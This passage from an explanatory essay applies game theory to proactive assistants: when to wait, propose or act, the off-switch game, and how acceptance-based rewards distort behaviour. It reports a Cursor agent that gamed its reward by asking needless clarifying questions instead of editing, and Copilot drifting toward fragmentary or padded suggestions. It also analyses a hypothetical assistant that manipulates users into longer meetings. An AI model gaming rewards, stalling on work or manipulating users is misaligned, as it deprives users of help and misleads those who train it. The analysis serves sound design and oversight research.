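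Leaders in a laboratory experiment did keep the advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 20 pairs of students play each version of a similar game for five rounds, with new partners each round. In the last round, 19 of the 20 leaders chose the leader's action when the signal was wrong 1% of the time, and 14 when it was wrong 10% of the time. Only 14 chose it when the signal was perfect, which Huck and Müller attributed mainly to boredom. Followers mostly trusted the signal, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they would ignore it.

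### What carries over to assistants

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, attribute Bagwell's result to the follower having nothing to learn from observing the leader. In the equilibrium, firm 2 already knows what firm 1 will do, so a report of firm 1's action is of no use to it. Observing the leader can help a follower only if the leader randomises or has private information about its own preferences.

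A user has this kind of private information. An assistant could know a user's policy perfectly and still not know what they will do about John's email, because the action depends on a hidden goal. The assistant therefore has a reason to observe the user's action, and noise reduces the value of observing it gradually, by 1.4 points per unit of error, instead of eliminating it at once. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies a leader with private information. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise the result, small noise then leaves the outcome close to Stackelberg's, except possibly in a range where leaders with different information act alike. The result applies only loosely to assistants, because Maggi's leader hides something that doesn't directly affect the follower's payoff, while a user's goal determines whether the assistant's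 proposal is good.

Bagwell's logic does apply when the assistant is already fairly sure of the goal. With the probabilities above, and no misreading, an assistant whose initial belief is over 0.7 will propose scheduling even after the user opens a reply. If its initial belief is under 0.2, it will wait even after the user opens the calendar. The user's action changes the assistant's choice only when the initial belief is between those values. For example, an assistant that started at 0.75 would propose scheduling even if the user had opened a reply deliberately to signal that it should leave the meeting alone.

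Observing the other side can also lower the observer's payoff. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games a small loss of this kind from observing the leader has the same effect as making the leader's action invisible. An assistant uses battery life and computing time to observe the user. When its belief is 0.6, it should accept a loss of up to 0.2 to see what the user opens, but it should accept no loss when its belief is 0.75.

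### Where the probabilities come from

So far the 0.8 and 0.3 have been assumptions. According to *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), one family of existing systems infers a person's goal and plans around it, but takes as given the list of possible goals and the link between actions and goals. Another family predicts the person's next action directly from past actions, which avoids listing goals but loses the information that different actions may serve the same purpose.

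A model of efficient behaviour can link the user's observed actions to their hidden goal. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses a grid of rooms with coloured keys and locked doors, where an actor heads for one of two destinations. A helper sees the whole grid but doesn't know which destination the actor is heading for. For each key or door the actor might be trying to reach, the helper counts the steps the actor would have wasted if that were the target, and assigns that target a likelihood proportional to exp(−wasted steps). If there are two candidates, with zero and two wasted steps, their likelihoods are about 0.88 and 0.12.

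In their worked example, the helper starts with a belief of 0.5 in each destination. After the actor has taken a few steps towards the blue key, the helper's belief in the matching destination is about 0.8. The helper fetches the key and opens the blue door, so the actor arrives in 11 steps instead of 17. The helper can infer the destination from the actor's steps because walking the wrong way would make the trip longer. People often make unnecessary taps on their phones, and may open the calendar only to see what day it is, so counting taps would presumably give weaker evidence about John's meeting.

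In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to produce the beliefs itself. Given a person's actions so far, the model lists several possible goals with a probability for each. It earns a reward when those goals make the observed actions likely, plus a bonus for spreading its probability over more than one goal. Training doesn't require labels for the true goals, so it suits homes and offices where nobody has recorded them. The bonus matters because, in their tasks, a helper that commits early to a wrong goal works towards it and then has to change course, while one that infers the goal late has little left to help with.

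The probabilities also differ between people. One user may always check the calendar before declining, and another may never check it. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop assistant that learns such habits from its user's reactions. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the assistant offers help at most of the moments when the user wants it and seldom interrupts at other times. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The improvement is large, but the study was small, and a score of 0.515 still means many wrong or missed offers.

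Coco's training also had to deal with incomplete feedback, because users can accept or dismiss only the offers the assistant makes. An assistant that learned only from these answers could make fewer and fewer offers, and so receive fewer answers to learn from. Shao and colleagues therefore have Coco search its records for moments when it made no offer and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. They count these as missed opportunities, but acknowledge that the user may not have wanted an offer.

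### How much to observe

In the meeting example, an assistant with more information never does worse if it uses the information correctly, because it can always ignore what it sees. Watching everything is therefore optimal in a model of this kind, unless the modeller includes a penalty for lost privacy or allows for users who behave differently when watched. The payoff table for John's meeting has no such penalty.

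The assistant can observe the user through a log of actions or through pictures of the screen. Nathani and colleagues chose a log for PARE and describe it as a natural privacy boundary, since the assistant observes which actions occur and not everything on display. An entry such as "opened the calendar" is also unambiguous. But the boundary protects less than it seems to, because PARE's assistant also receives emails in full and can look up data in any app. A designer who wanted a real boundary would have to restrict those lookups too.

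Screenshots show things that PARE's log leaves out. If the user has typed "Sorry, I can't" but not yet sent it, a screenshot reveals their goal. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) defines an assistant's observation as a screenshot, the time, details such as the active app's name and window title, and a profile of the user. Its dataset covers over 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, with one screenshot per second. The clues to why someone turned to an AI were often in earlier screenshots rather than the latest one, so an assistant that keeps only the current screen would miss them.

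Keeping a history increases the risk to privacy. *FOCAL* (2026) notes that desktop screenshots can expose private documents, chats and login details. Tang and colleagues had a model flag sensitive images, let the volunteers decide what to keep, and then ran a rule-based filter over the rest. That is practical for a dataset collected once, but an assistant in daily use can't ask its user to review a screenshot every second.

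The designer must also choose where to process the observations. Nathani and colleagues strongly favour models that run on the user's own device, so that nothing has to go to an outside server. Coco shows that this is feasible on a powerful desktop machine. Its observing model runs locally, skips screenshots that have barely changed, and writes short text notes about what the user is doing. When it decides to help, it passes relevant notes to a second agent that does the work. If that second agent runs on a remote server, those notes leave the user's machine without the screenshots.

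Nathani and colleagues suggest a similar division for phones, though they haven't tested it. A small model on the phone would observe, and a larger remote model would start only after the user accepts a proposal. By accepting, the user would agree both to the task and to sending data off the phone, so the proposal ought to list that data. For John's meeting, it might be one email and one afternoon of the calendar.

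## Setting the payoffs: when to wait, propose or act

In the calendar example, the assistant could only wait or propose, and proposing was better above a belief of 0.4. The payoff table for the meeting invitation also includes payoffs for scheduling the meeting without asking. With this third option, the assistant needs a second threshold, above which it should act on its own.

### Two thresholds

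Let b be the assistant's belief that the user wants to schedule. Assume for now that the assistant maximises the user's payoff and that the user answers every proposal correctly. Waiting is then worth 0 and proposing 5b − 2, as before. Acting scores 4 or −8, so its expected value is

4b − 8(1 − b) = 12b − 8

The assistant should choose the option with the highest value. Acting is better than proposing when 12b − 8 > 5b − 2, or when b is above 6/7 (about 0.86).

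| Belief | Waiting | Proposing | Acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | −4.4 | wait |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | propose |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | propose |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2.75 | 3.4 | act |

The first three beliefs are those the assistant held after seeing the user open a reply, before seeing anything, and after seeing the user open the calendar. The assistant should ask even in the last of these cases.

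Horvitz derived thresholds of this kind in 1999. He drew each option's expected value as a straight line against the probability of the goal, and the thresholds are where the lines cross. To find one, compare a bolder option with a more cautious one. The loss is how much worse the bolder option is when the user doesn't have the goal, and the gain is how much better it is when they do. Then

threshold = loss / (loss + gain)

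Proposing instead of waiting gains 3 points if the booking is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so proposing is better when the probability that the booking is right is above 2/5. Acting instead of proposing gains only 1 point, because the user doesn't have to answer, and risks losing 6, because a wrong booking scores −8 and a refused proposal −2. The threshold for acting is therefore 6/7.

Maes and Kozierok's calendar program also had two thresholds, which its users set directly. Horvitz's scheduling system, LookOut, let users either set the thresholds or enter values for the outcomes, which it used to calculate them. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold directly still implies a judgement about harms and benefits. For example, a user who lets the system book without asking only above a probability of 0.9 is treating the extra harm of a wrong booking as nine times the benefit of skipping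 a question.

PARE's assistant can't act without permission, so it would propose at every belief above 0.4. In this example, the restriction reduces the user's payoff only slightly, by 0.65 points per email at a belief of 0.95 and never by more than 1 point.

All this assumes the assistant's beliefs are accurate. Suppose its belief that the user wants to schedule a meeting is 0.9 for every email in a group, but the user wants to schedule one for only 70% of them. The assistant books the meetings without asking and earns 0.4 points per email on average, whereas proposing them would have earned 1.5.

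### What moves the thresholds

The payoffs depend on the user's situation, so the thresholds do too. Horvitz gives several examples. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. It does less harm on a large screen, where a new window covers less of the user's work. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

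A small change to the payoffs can make proposing never worthwhile. Suppose the user is busy and any proposal scores 2 points less than in the table, so a wanted one scores 1 and an unwanted one −4. Proposing then beats waiting only at beliefs above 0.8, but acting already beats waiting above 2/3. The assistant should therefore wait below 2/3 and book the meeting above it, without ever asking. Few people would want an assistant that stops asking because they are busy. The model leads to this result because it has no option to ask later.

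By default, LookOut used a timing model to decide how long to wait before offering help. The model was based on studies such as one in which Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service. The time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, so a bad guess disturbed the user less.

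If the assistant can propose later, waiting is worth more than 0 because the assistant may learn something in the meantime. In the calendar example, if delay carries no penalty, an assistant with an initial belief below 0.7 does better by waiting to see what the user opens than by proposing at once. So the threshold of 0.4 is right for the assistant's last chance to help, and the threshold should be higher before then.

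An assistant can also do only part of a task. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. In the payoff table, this option would be an extra row with a smaller gain than a booking and a much smaller loss.

Points are fine for an illustration, but a working assistant needs payoffs that somebody can measure. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, applied Horvitz's approach to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and measured everything in time. A suggestion costs the time it takes to check, plus any time spent waiting for it to appear. If the programmer accepts it, they only have to edit it instead of writing the code themselves. On average it saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above

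(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

If checking takes 5 seconds, writing 40 and editing 15, and there is no wait, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%.

Mozannar and colleagues' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they instead predicted whether programmers would accept each suggestion and proposed hiding the ones almost certain to be rejected. In records from 535 programmers, this method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected.

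Their results also support Horvitz's emphasis on attention. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion. With those labels, a model correctly predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions doesn't record whether the programmer was reading or thinking about something else.

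### The off-switch game

In the original table, asking is the best choice over a wide range of beliefs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why. It examines when a robot would have reason to let a human switch it off, using a game with the same structure as a proposal.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. For the meeting assistant, these options correspond to acting, waiting and proposing, in that order.

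Let U be what the action is worth to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot and the human share the same payoff, so this is an assistance game.

Suppose that asking is free and the human judges correctly. Then asking is never worse than the alternatives, and the proof is short. Take any possible value of U. If it is positive, the human allows the action and the result is U. If it is negative, the human stops the robot and the result is 0. Asking therefore yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. That is at least as much as acting, which yields U, and at least as much as switching off, which yields 0. Since this holds for every value of U, it also holds on average, whatever the robot believes:

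average of max(U, 0) ≥ the larger of (average of U) and 0

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better than acting, because the human blocks harmful actions, and strictly better than switching off, because the human allows useful ones.

In the meeting example, U is 4 with probability b and −8 otherwise, so free asking is worth 4b. That is 8(1 − b) more than acting and 4b more than waiting. Asking therefore beats the assistant's best alternative by the smaller of these two amounts. This gain is 2.4 points when b is 0.6 and peaks at about 2.7 when b is 2/3, where acting and waiting are equally good. It is zero when b is 0 or 1, because an assistant that is already certain learns nothing from the answer.

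The result also requires the human's answer to depend on U. If the human allowed actions at random, asking would produce a random mixture of acting and switching off, and its expected payoff couldn't exceed that of the better option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot that aims to maximize the human's payoff has no reason to leave itself exposed to. Such a robot does have a reason to let itself be switched off by a person who knows what they want.

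They warn designers against making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to ask but less useful, and in their simulations this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. An assistant with a belief of 0.35 when the truth is 0.6 would stay silent about John's email and lose the user a point each time.

### When asking has a price

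Proposals take up a user's time. In the payoff table, having to answer one costs the user 1 point if they want the meeting and 2 if they don't, which averages b + 2(1 − b), or 2 − b. Subtracting this from the value of free asking gives

4b − (2 − b) = 5b − 2

which is the value of a proposal from before. The two thresholds are simply the beliefs at which the benefit of asking equals its cost.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a more general version in which the human first sends the robot a list of choices. If the problem is how much butter to put in a risotto, the list might include preferring 6.5 units to 3.5. The robot estimates the human's tastes from the list and compares a new recipe with the best one the human already knows. It can then use the new recipe, keep the old one or let the human decide.

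When sending messages carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's tastes should never ask, even if the human never makes mistakes. An uncertain robot should ask only if the expected improvement makes up for the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. This is only partly right for a phone assistant, because interruptions do burden the user, and an assistant designed without a penalty for them would ask about everything.

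Something like this happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes training a coding agent on rewards based partly on the edits it made. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but this reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of edits kept falling. The developers noticed and changed the reward.

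Benavoli and colleagues also tested how the way a robot estimates the human's tastes affects its choices. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 slightly unreliable preferences, a robot that kept only its best estimate never let the human decide. Robots that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes let the human decide. So an assistant that outputs only its best guess, such as "the user wants to schedule", lacks the information to decide whether to ask.

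### When the user answers wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler has very little, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

To model less extreme cases, they assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability

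1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 4, a user would allow a wanted meeting 73% of the time and an unwanted one 12% of the time. At a belief of 0.9, free asking would then earn about 2.5 points and acting 2.8, so the assistant should act. With a user who never made mistakes, free asking would have earned 3.6.

If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

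σ² × (the human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, averaged over the robot's belief. A robot gains more from asking when it is unsure and the human's answers track U closely, and less when it is already confident and the human may overrule it by mistake.

Bell curves don't suit an example with only two possible goals. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They show that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average gain when good, its average loss when bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each of those two cases. Free asking is worth

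b × (chance of allowing a good action) × gain − (1 − b) × (chance of allowing a bad action) × loss

(In the second half of this formula, the printed theorem uses the chance of a correct judgement where it should use the chance of a mistake, as the proof does.) The robot should therefore act without asking when the good actions that the human would wrongly block outweigh the bad ones that the human would rightly stop.

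Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as someone who deliberately minimises their own payoff. Benavoli and colleagues criticise this as counterintuitive. Their objection is fair as a point about psychology, but it doesn't affect the calculation, which depends only on the rates of the two kinds of mistake.

A phone user is probably more likely to accept a bad proposal than to refuse a good one, since accepting takes one tap and the proposal looks helpful. Suppose a user accepts every proposal they want and, through carelessness, 40% of those they don't want. With the interruption costs included, an unwanted proposal now scores

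0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2) = −5.2

and the value of proposing falls from 5b − 2 to

3b − 5.2(1 − b) = 8.2b − 5.2

The assistant should now propose only at beliefs between about 0.63 and 0.74, so at its initial belief of 0.6 it should wait. The upper threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.74 because a careless user's answer gives less protection against a wrong booking, so it is less worth asking for. If the user accepted half of all unwanted proposals, proposing would not be the best choice at any belief.

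### PARE's rewards

So far, the assistant has maximised the user's payoff. PARE uses two other rewards. The task success reward, given at the end of the scenario, is 1 if the final state of the phone fulfils the user's goals and 0 if not. The acceptance reward is +1 when the user accepts a proposal, −1 when the user refuses one, and 0 otherwise.

Nathani and colleagues have so far used success and acceptance to compare assistants, but they also suggest training assistants on them. Flaws in the rewards would then matter more, because training would push the assistant to exploit them.

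With a user who answers correctly, a proposal's expected acceptance reward is

b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1

With a reward of +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a refusal, the assistant expects to gain from proposing only when its belief b is above 0.5, but the user benefits from proposals when b is above 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the assistant therefore stays silent even though a proposal would help the user on average. At a belief of 0.45, the user would gain an average of 0.25 points from a proposal, but the assistant would expect to lose 0.1. The thresholds differ because the reward weights refusals and acceptances equally, whereas the payoff table gives a refusal a weight of 2 and an acceptance a weight of 3.

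Adding the success reward can make up for this. Nathani and colleagues don't say how to weigh the two rewards, so suppose a designer just adds them. Suppose also that a user who wants the meeting would manage to schedule it alone with probability q before the scenario ends, and that the assistant always succeeds once the user accepts. A wanted proposal then raises the expected success reward by 1 − q, and the threshold for proposing becomes

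1 / (3 − q)

This is 0.5 if the user would always manage alone, 0.4 if they would manage half the time, and 0.33 if they never would. The match at one half is a coincidence. The success reward depends only on whether the meeting ends up in the calendar, so saving the user five of the six moves needed to put it there doesn't increase the reward.

A designer can also choose acceptance rewards to produce a particular threshold. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe doing this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* for the Cursor feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0, so the model does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for refusal produce a threshold of t. For John's meeting, these would be 0.6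 and −0.4, which are the user's own payoffs of 3 and −2 divided by five.

### Acceptance as a rate

In the main text, Nathani and colleagues define acceptance as the share of proposals that the user accepts. This creates a different incentive from adding up +1s and −1s. For example, there might be 100 emails, with the assistant's belief at 0.9 for ten of them and 0.6 for the other 90. One assistant makes proposals about only the ten, and another about all 100.

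| | Proposes on 10 | Proposes on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected acceptances | 9 | 63 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 63% |
| Total of +1s and −1s | 8 | 26 |
| User's total payoff | 25 | 115 |

The more talkative assistant is worth over four times as much to the user but has a much lower acceptance rate. An assistant that maximised the rate would make a few very safe proposals and otherwise stay silent. If an assistant never proposed anything, its rate would be zero divided by zero, so anyone implementing the measure has to decide how to score it. Nathani and colleagues also report how often each assistant makes proposals, and treat a lower figure as better. In this example, that measure would also favour the less useful assistant. The success rate should partly correct the ranking, because an assistant that rarely offers help completes few tasks.

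The running total gives the same +1 for a large favour as for a trivial one, so the assistant can score more by splitting one task into several offers. Offering to schedule John's meeting would earn 1, but offering to open the calendar, then to start a new event, then to fill in the title would earn 3. With the separate offers, the user would have to answer more questions and get less help from each.

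Mozannar and colleagues found that when coding assistants choose suggestions by their chance of acceptance, they can favour fragments over complete pieces of code and lower the quality of suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. An early version of its new training instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

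The +1/−1 rule also doesn't penalise proposals that the user ignores. If a premature proposal makes the user go and read John's email first, the reward is 0, even though the interruption was bad for the user. Training on this reward therefore wouldn't discourage premature proposals. The acceptance rate does count an ignored proposal against the assistant.

### Careless acceptance

The distortion is worst when users accept things they shouldn't. Take the user who accepts every wanted proposal and 40% of unwanted ones, and an assistant with a belief of 0.3. The chance of acceptance is

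0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

The expected reward is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, so under the +1/−1 rule the assistant should propose. The user's expected payoff is

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−5.2) = −2.74

With this careless user, the assistant proposes under the rule whenever its belief is above 1/6, but the user benefits only when it is above about 0.63. The assistant therefore proposes far too readily, although the same rewards make it propose slightly too rarely with a careful user.

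The success reward reduces the problem if the end-of-scenario check tests for unwanted meetings. Suppose the user would have handled John's email correctly alone. Proposing at a belief of 0.3 then lowers the expected success reward by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The total falls from 0.16 to −0.12, so the assistant stays silent. But the combined rewards still make proposing the better choice at any belief above 0.375, well below 0.63. Under these rewards, a wrongly accepted meeting counts as one lost success offset by one acceptance, although it is the worst outcome in the payoff table.

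Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that some people would accept proposals without checking them, and that their user simulator doesn't model such differences in trust. They instruct the simulator to be strict and reject vague or mistaken proposals, so an assistant trained with it would learn from a simulated user who is more careful than many real ones.

A designer could borrow GitHub's idea and reward only acceptances that last. If the user deletes the meeting an hour later, the assistant would lose its +1 and take a penalty for the cancellation. This would catch mistakes the user notices, but not an unwanted meeting they attend because cancelling would be awkward.

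### An assistant with different interests

An assistant may also have an aim that conflicts with the user's, for example if its developer earns money from every minute of a video call. The user can still refuse any proposal, but a model from political science shows that being able to refuse can offer little protection.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers an official who wants the largest possible budget but needs voters to approve it. The official, or agenda setter, makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, a default budget fixed by law takes effect. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. A voter votes yes if the proposal is at least as good for them as the default.

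Romer and Rosenthal wrote about public spending, so applying their model to an assistant is an inference. Suppose the user wants a 30-minute meeting with John, and dislikes a meeting that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount. If the user refuses the assistant's proposal, the meeting lasts the default 10 minutes, which is 20 minutes short of the ideal. The user will therefore accept a meeting up to 20 minutes longer than the ideal, so an assistant that favours long meetings can get the user to accept 50 minutes.

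| Default length | Longest meeting the user accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

At 50 minutes the user is as well off as with the default, so this result assumes that the user accepts a proposal when indifferent. If they would refuse, the assistant could propose 49 minutes instead. A helpful assistant would have proposed 30 minutes, which is what the user wanted.

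The worse the default, the more the assistant can get the user to accept. In an example from Romer and Rosenthal, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve. Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that voters can be better off if an official may raise some tax without asking them, because they can then reject a proposal and still have some service.

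Before 1987, if voters in an Oregon school district rejected its proposed levy, the default was often very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test with phone users.

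An assistant has less power than a school official in one respect, because its user can usually do the job by hand. If setting the meeting to 30 minutes by hand is as much of a nuisance as a meeting that is 5 minutes too long, the user will refuse anything over 35 minutes, whatever the default. The assistant's power depends on how much work it saves the user, so its power grows as apps become more tedious to use or as people forget how to do things without help.

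The model also leaves out bargaining and uncertainty. Romer and Rosenthal's official makes a single proposal and knows exactly what the voters want, while an assistant deals with the same user every day and has to guess what the user wants. A user who regularly gets 50-minute proposals may start refusing them. Letting the user change the length before accepting would help immediately, because the offer would no longer be take-it-or-leave-it. LookOut allowed this in the 1990s by showing the user a draft appointment to edit. PARE's user can only accept, refuse or ignore a proposal.

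None of this would show up in PARE's acceptance reward. The user accepts the 50-minute meeting every time, so the assistant earns +1 for each proposal, while the user gains nothing over the default. A developer could look for the problem by comparing the meetings that users accept with the ones they set up by hand. If the accepted ones are consistently 20 minutes longer, the assistant is probably not proposing what its users would have chosen.

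## Predicting how a user acts when an assistant is watching

In the calendar example, users followed fixed habits regardless of what the assistant did. After a month, a user may have noticed that opening the calendar brings up a proposal and opening a reply doesn't. The user may then start choosing the first tap partly to get or avoid a proposal, much as firm 1 chose its output with firm 2's response in mind.

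Unlike the two firms, a user and a helpful assistant mostly share interests, so it makes sense to start there and add conflicts later.

### What a revealing first action is worth

In the calendar example, an assistant that could only wait or propose averaged 1.2 points per email by proposing only when the user opened the calendar. If every user who wanted the meeting opened the calendar and everyone else opened a reply, the average would rise to 1.8, the same as if the assistant knew each user's goal.

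The gain of 0.6 comes from 24 emails in every 100. In 12 of them, the user wants to schedule but would have opened a reply out of habit. Opening the calendar instead brings a proposal worth 3 points, which adds 0.36 to the average. In the other 12, the user wants to decline but would have opened the calendar, perhaps to check for a conflict. Going straight to the reply instead avoids a proposal worth −2 points, which adds 0.24.

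Changing a habit takes effort, so a user who wants the meeting should accept a detour that requires up to 3 points of effort, and a user who wants to decline should accept one that requires up to 2. If the detour required 2.5 points, only the users who want the meeting would take it, and the average would rise to just 1.26. On a phone the detour usually requires much less effort. In the payoff table, a proposal that saves five taps is worth 3 points, so one extra tap should count as about 0.6 points of effort.

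The assistant's policy is the same throughout this calculation, and only the user has changed. But the user has to know how the assistant responds to each action, which is hard to learn if the policy changes with every software update.

### The assistance game

The usual model of a person and a machine with shared interests is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by observing them, and assumes that they act as they would if nobody were learning from them. The cooperative version makes the person a player, who may act partly in order to teach. Formally, the game is

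M = (S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ)

S, the actions A_H and A_R, and T play the same roles as in PARE's model. Θ is the set of possible goals. R is a single reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, both actions and the true goal θ. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Both players know all of this except θ, which only the human knows.

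In this original version, both players act at the same time in each step. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, described below, the human acts first, as in PARE.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that people can gain by teaching a robot. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

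Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth exactly as much as 51 of each:

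92 × (1 − θ) = 51

A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach the robot quickly over those that earn the most immediate reward.

### Four levels of reasoning

Finding the best pair of policies in an assistance game usually takes too long for a robot to do while it works. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which a four-level chain of reasoning is enough.

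| Level | Player | What the player assumes |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | human | nothing about the robot; acts as if alone |
| R1 | robot | the human is H0 |
| H2 | human | the robot is R1 |
| R3 | robot | the human is H2 |

R1 is the robot of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which takes the human's actions literally. H2 is a human who uses actions as signals, and R3 is a robot that interprets actions as signals.

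In the paper's example, a human and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, with the human going first. The shape can be an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. Both players score 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

A human at level H0 who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the L can start with either block, and so places it at the side half the time. Let b be R1's belief that the human wants the wide shape. When R1 sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

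new belief = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is a ceiling on what R1 can learn, because the formula already assumes that the human never makes a mistake.

If b = 0.2, then 20 out of 100 humans want the wide shape, and all of them place a block at the side. The other 80 want the L, and 40 of them also place a block at the side. R1's new belief is therefore 20/60, or one third. Since the L is still more likely, R1 puts its own block on top and completes the L.

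A human who wants the wide shape can't prevent this. If they put their block on top instead, R1 is certain that they want the L and puts its block at the side, which again makes an L. Either way they score 0 instead of 2. The same happens whenever b is below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

### How signalling removes the ceiling

H2 chooses a block by predicting R1's response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let H2 imagine an R1 that occasionally picks the worse action, more often when the two actions are close in value. With b = 0.2 and a moderate amount of this noise (each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected score), R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, but after a block on top it mistakenly adds another on top only 12% of the time. H2 can then expect the following scores.

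| H2's goal | Places block at the side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the wide shape should still start at the side. H0 had no preference between starting an L at the side and starting it on top, but a human who wants the L should now start on top, because R1 is then less likely to make a mistake.

When R3 sees a block at the side, it infers that the human wants the wide shape, because someone who wanted the L would have started on top. Its belief in the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 1, and it completes that shape.

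When b is below one third, the signal depends on the noise in the imagined R1. If R1 never made mistakes, it would complete an L whatever the human did, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either block. Less noise weakens the signal. If R1 were ten times as sensitive to differences in value, a human who wants the L would gain only 0.0025 points by starting on top, compared with 0.44 in the table. A perfectly rational human would still act on such a small difference, but a real one wouldn't notice it.

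Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium of the whole game, under these conditions:

- Every goal has at least one action that is best for H2 under that goal and under no other.
- These signals are free, so a human who uses one can still reach the score that the pair would get if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both players are perfectly rational, in the limit.

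The block example meets the conditions because the order in which the players build an L doesn't matter. The algorithm checks the first two conditions before it returns a solution, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

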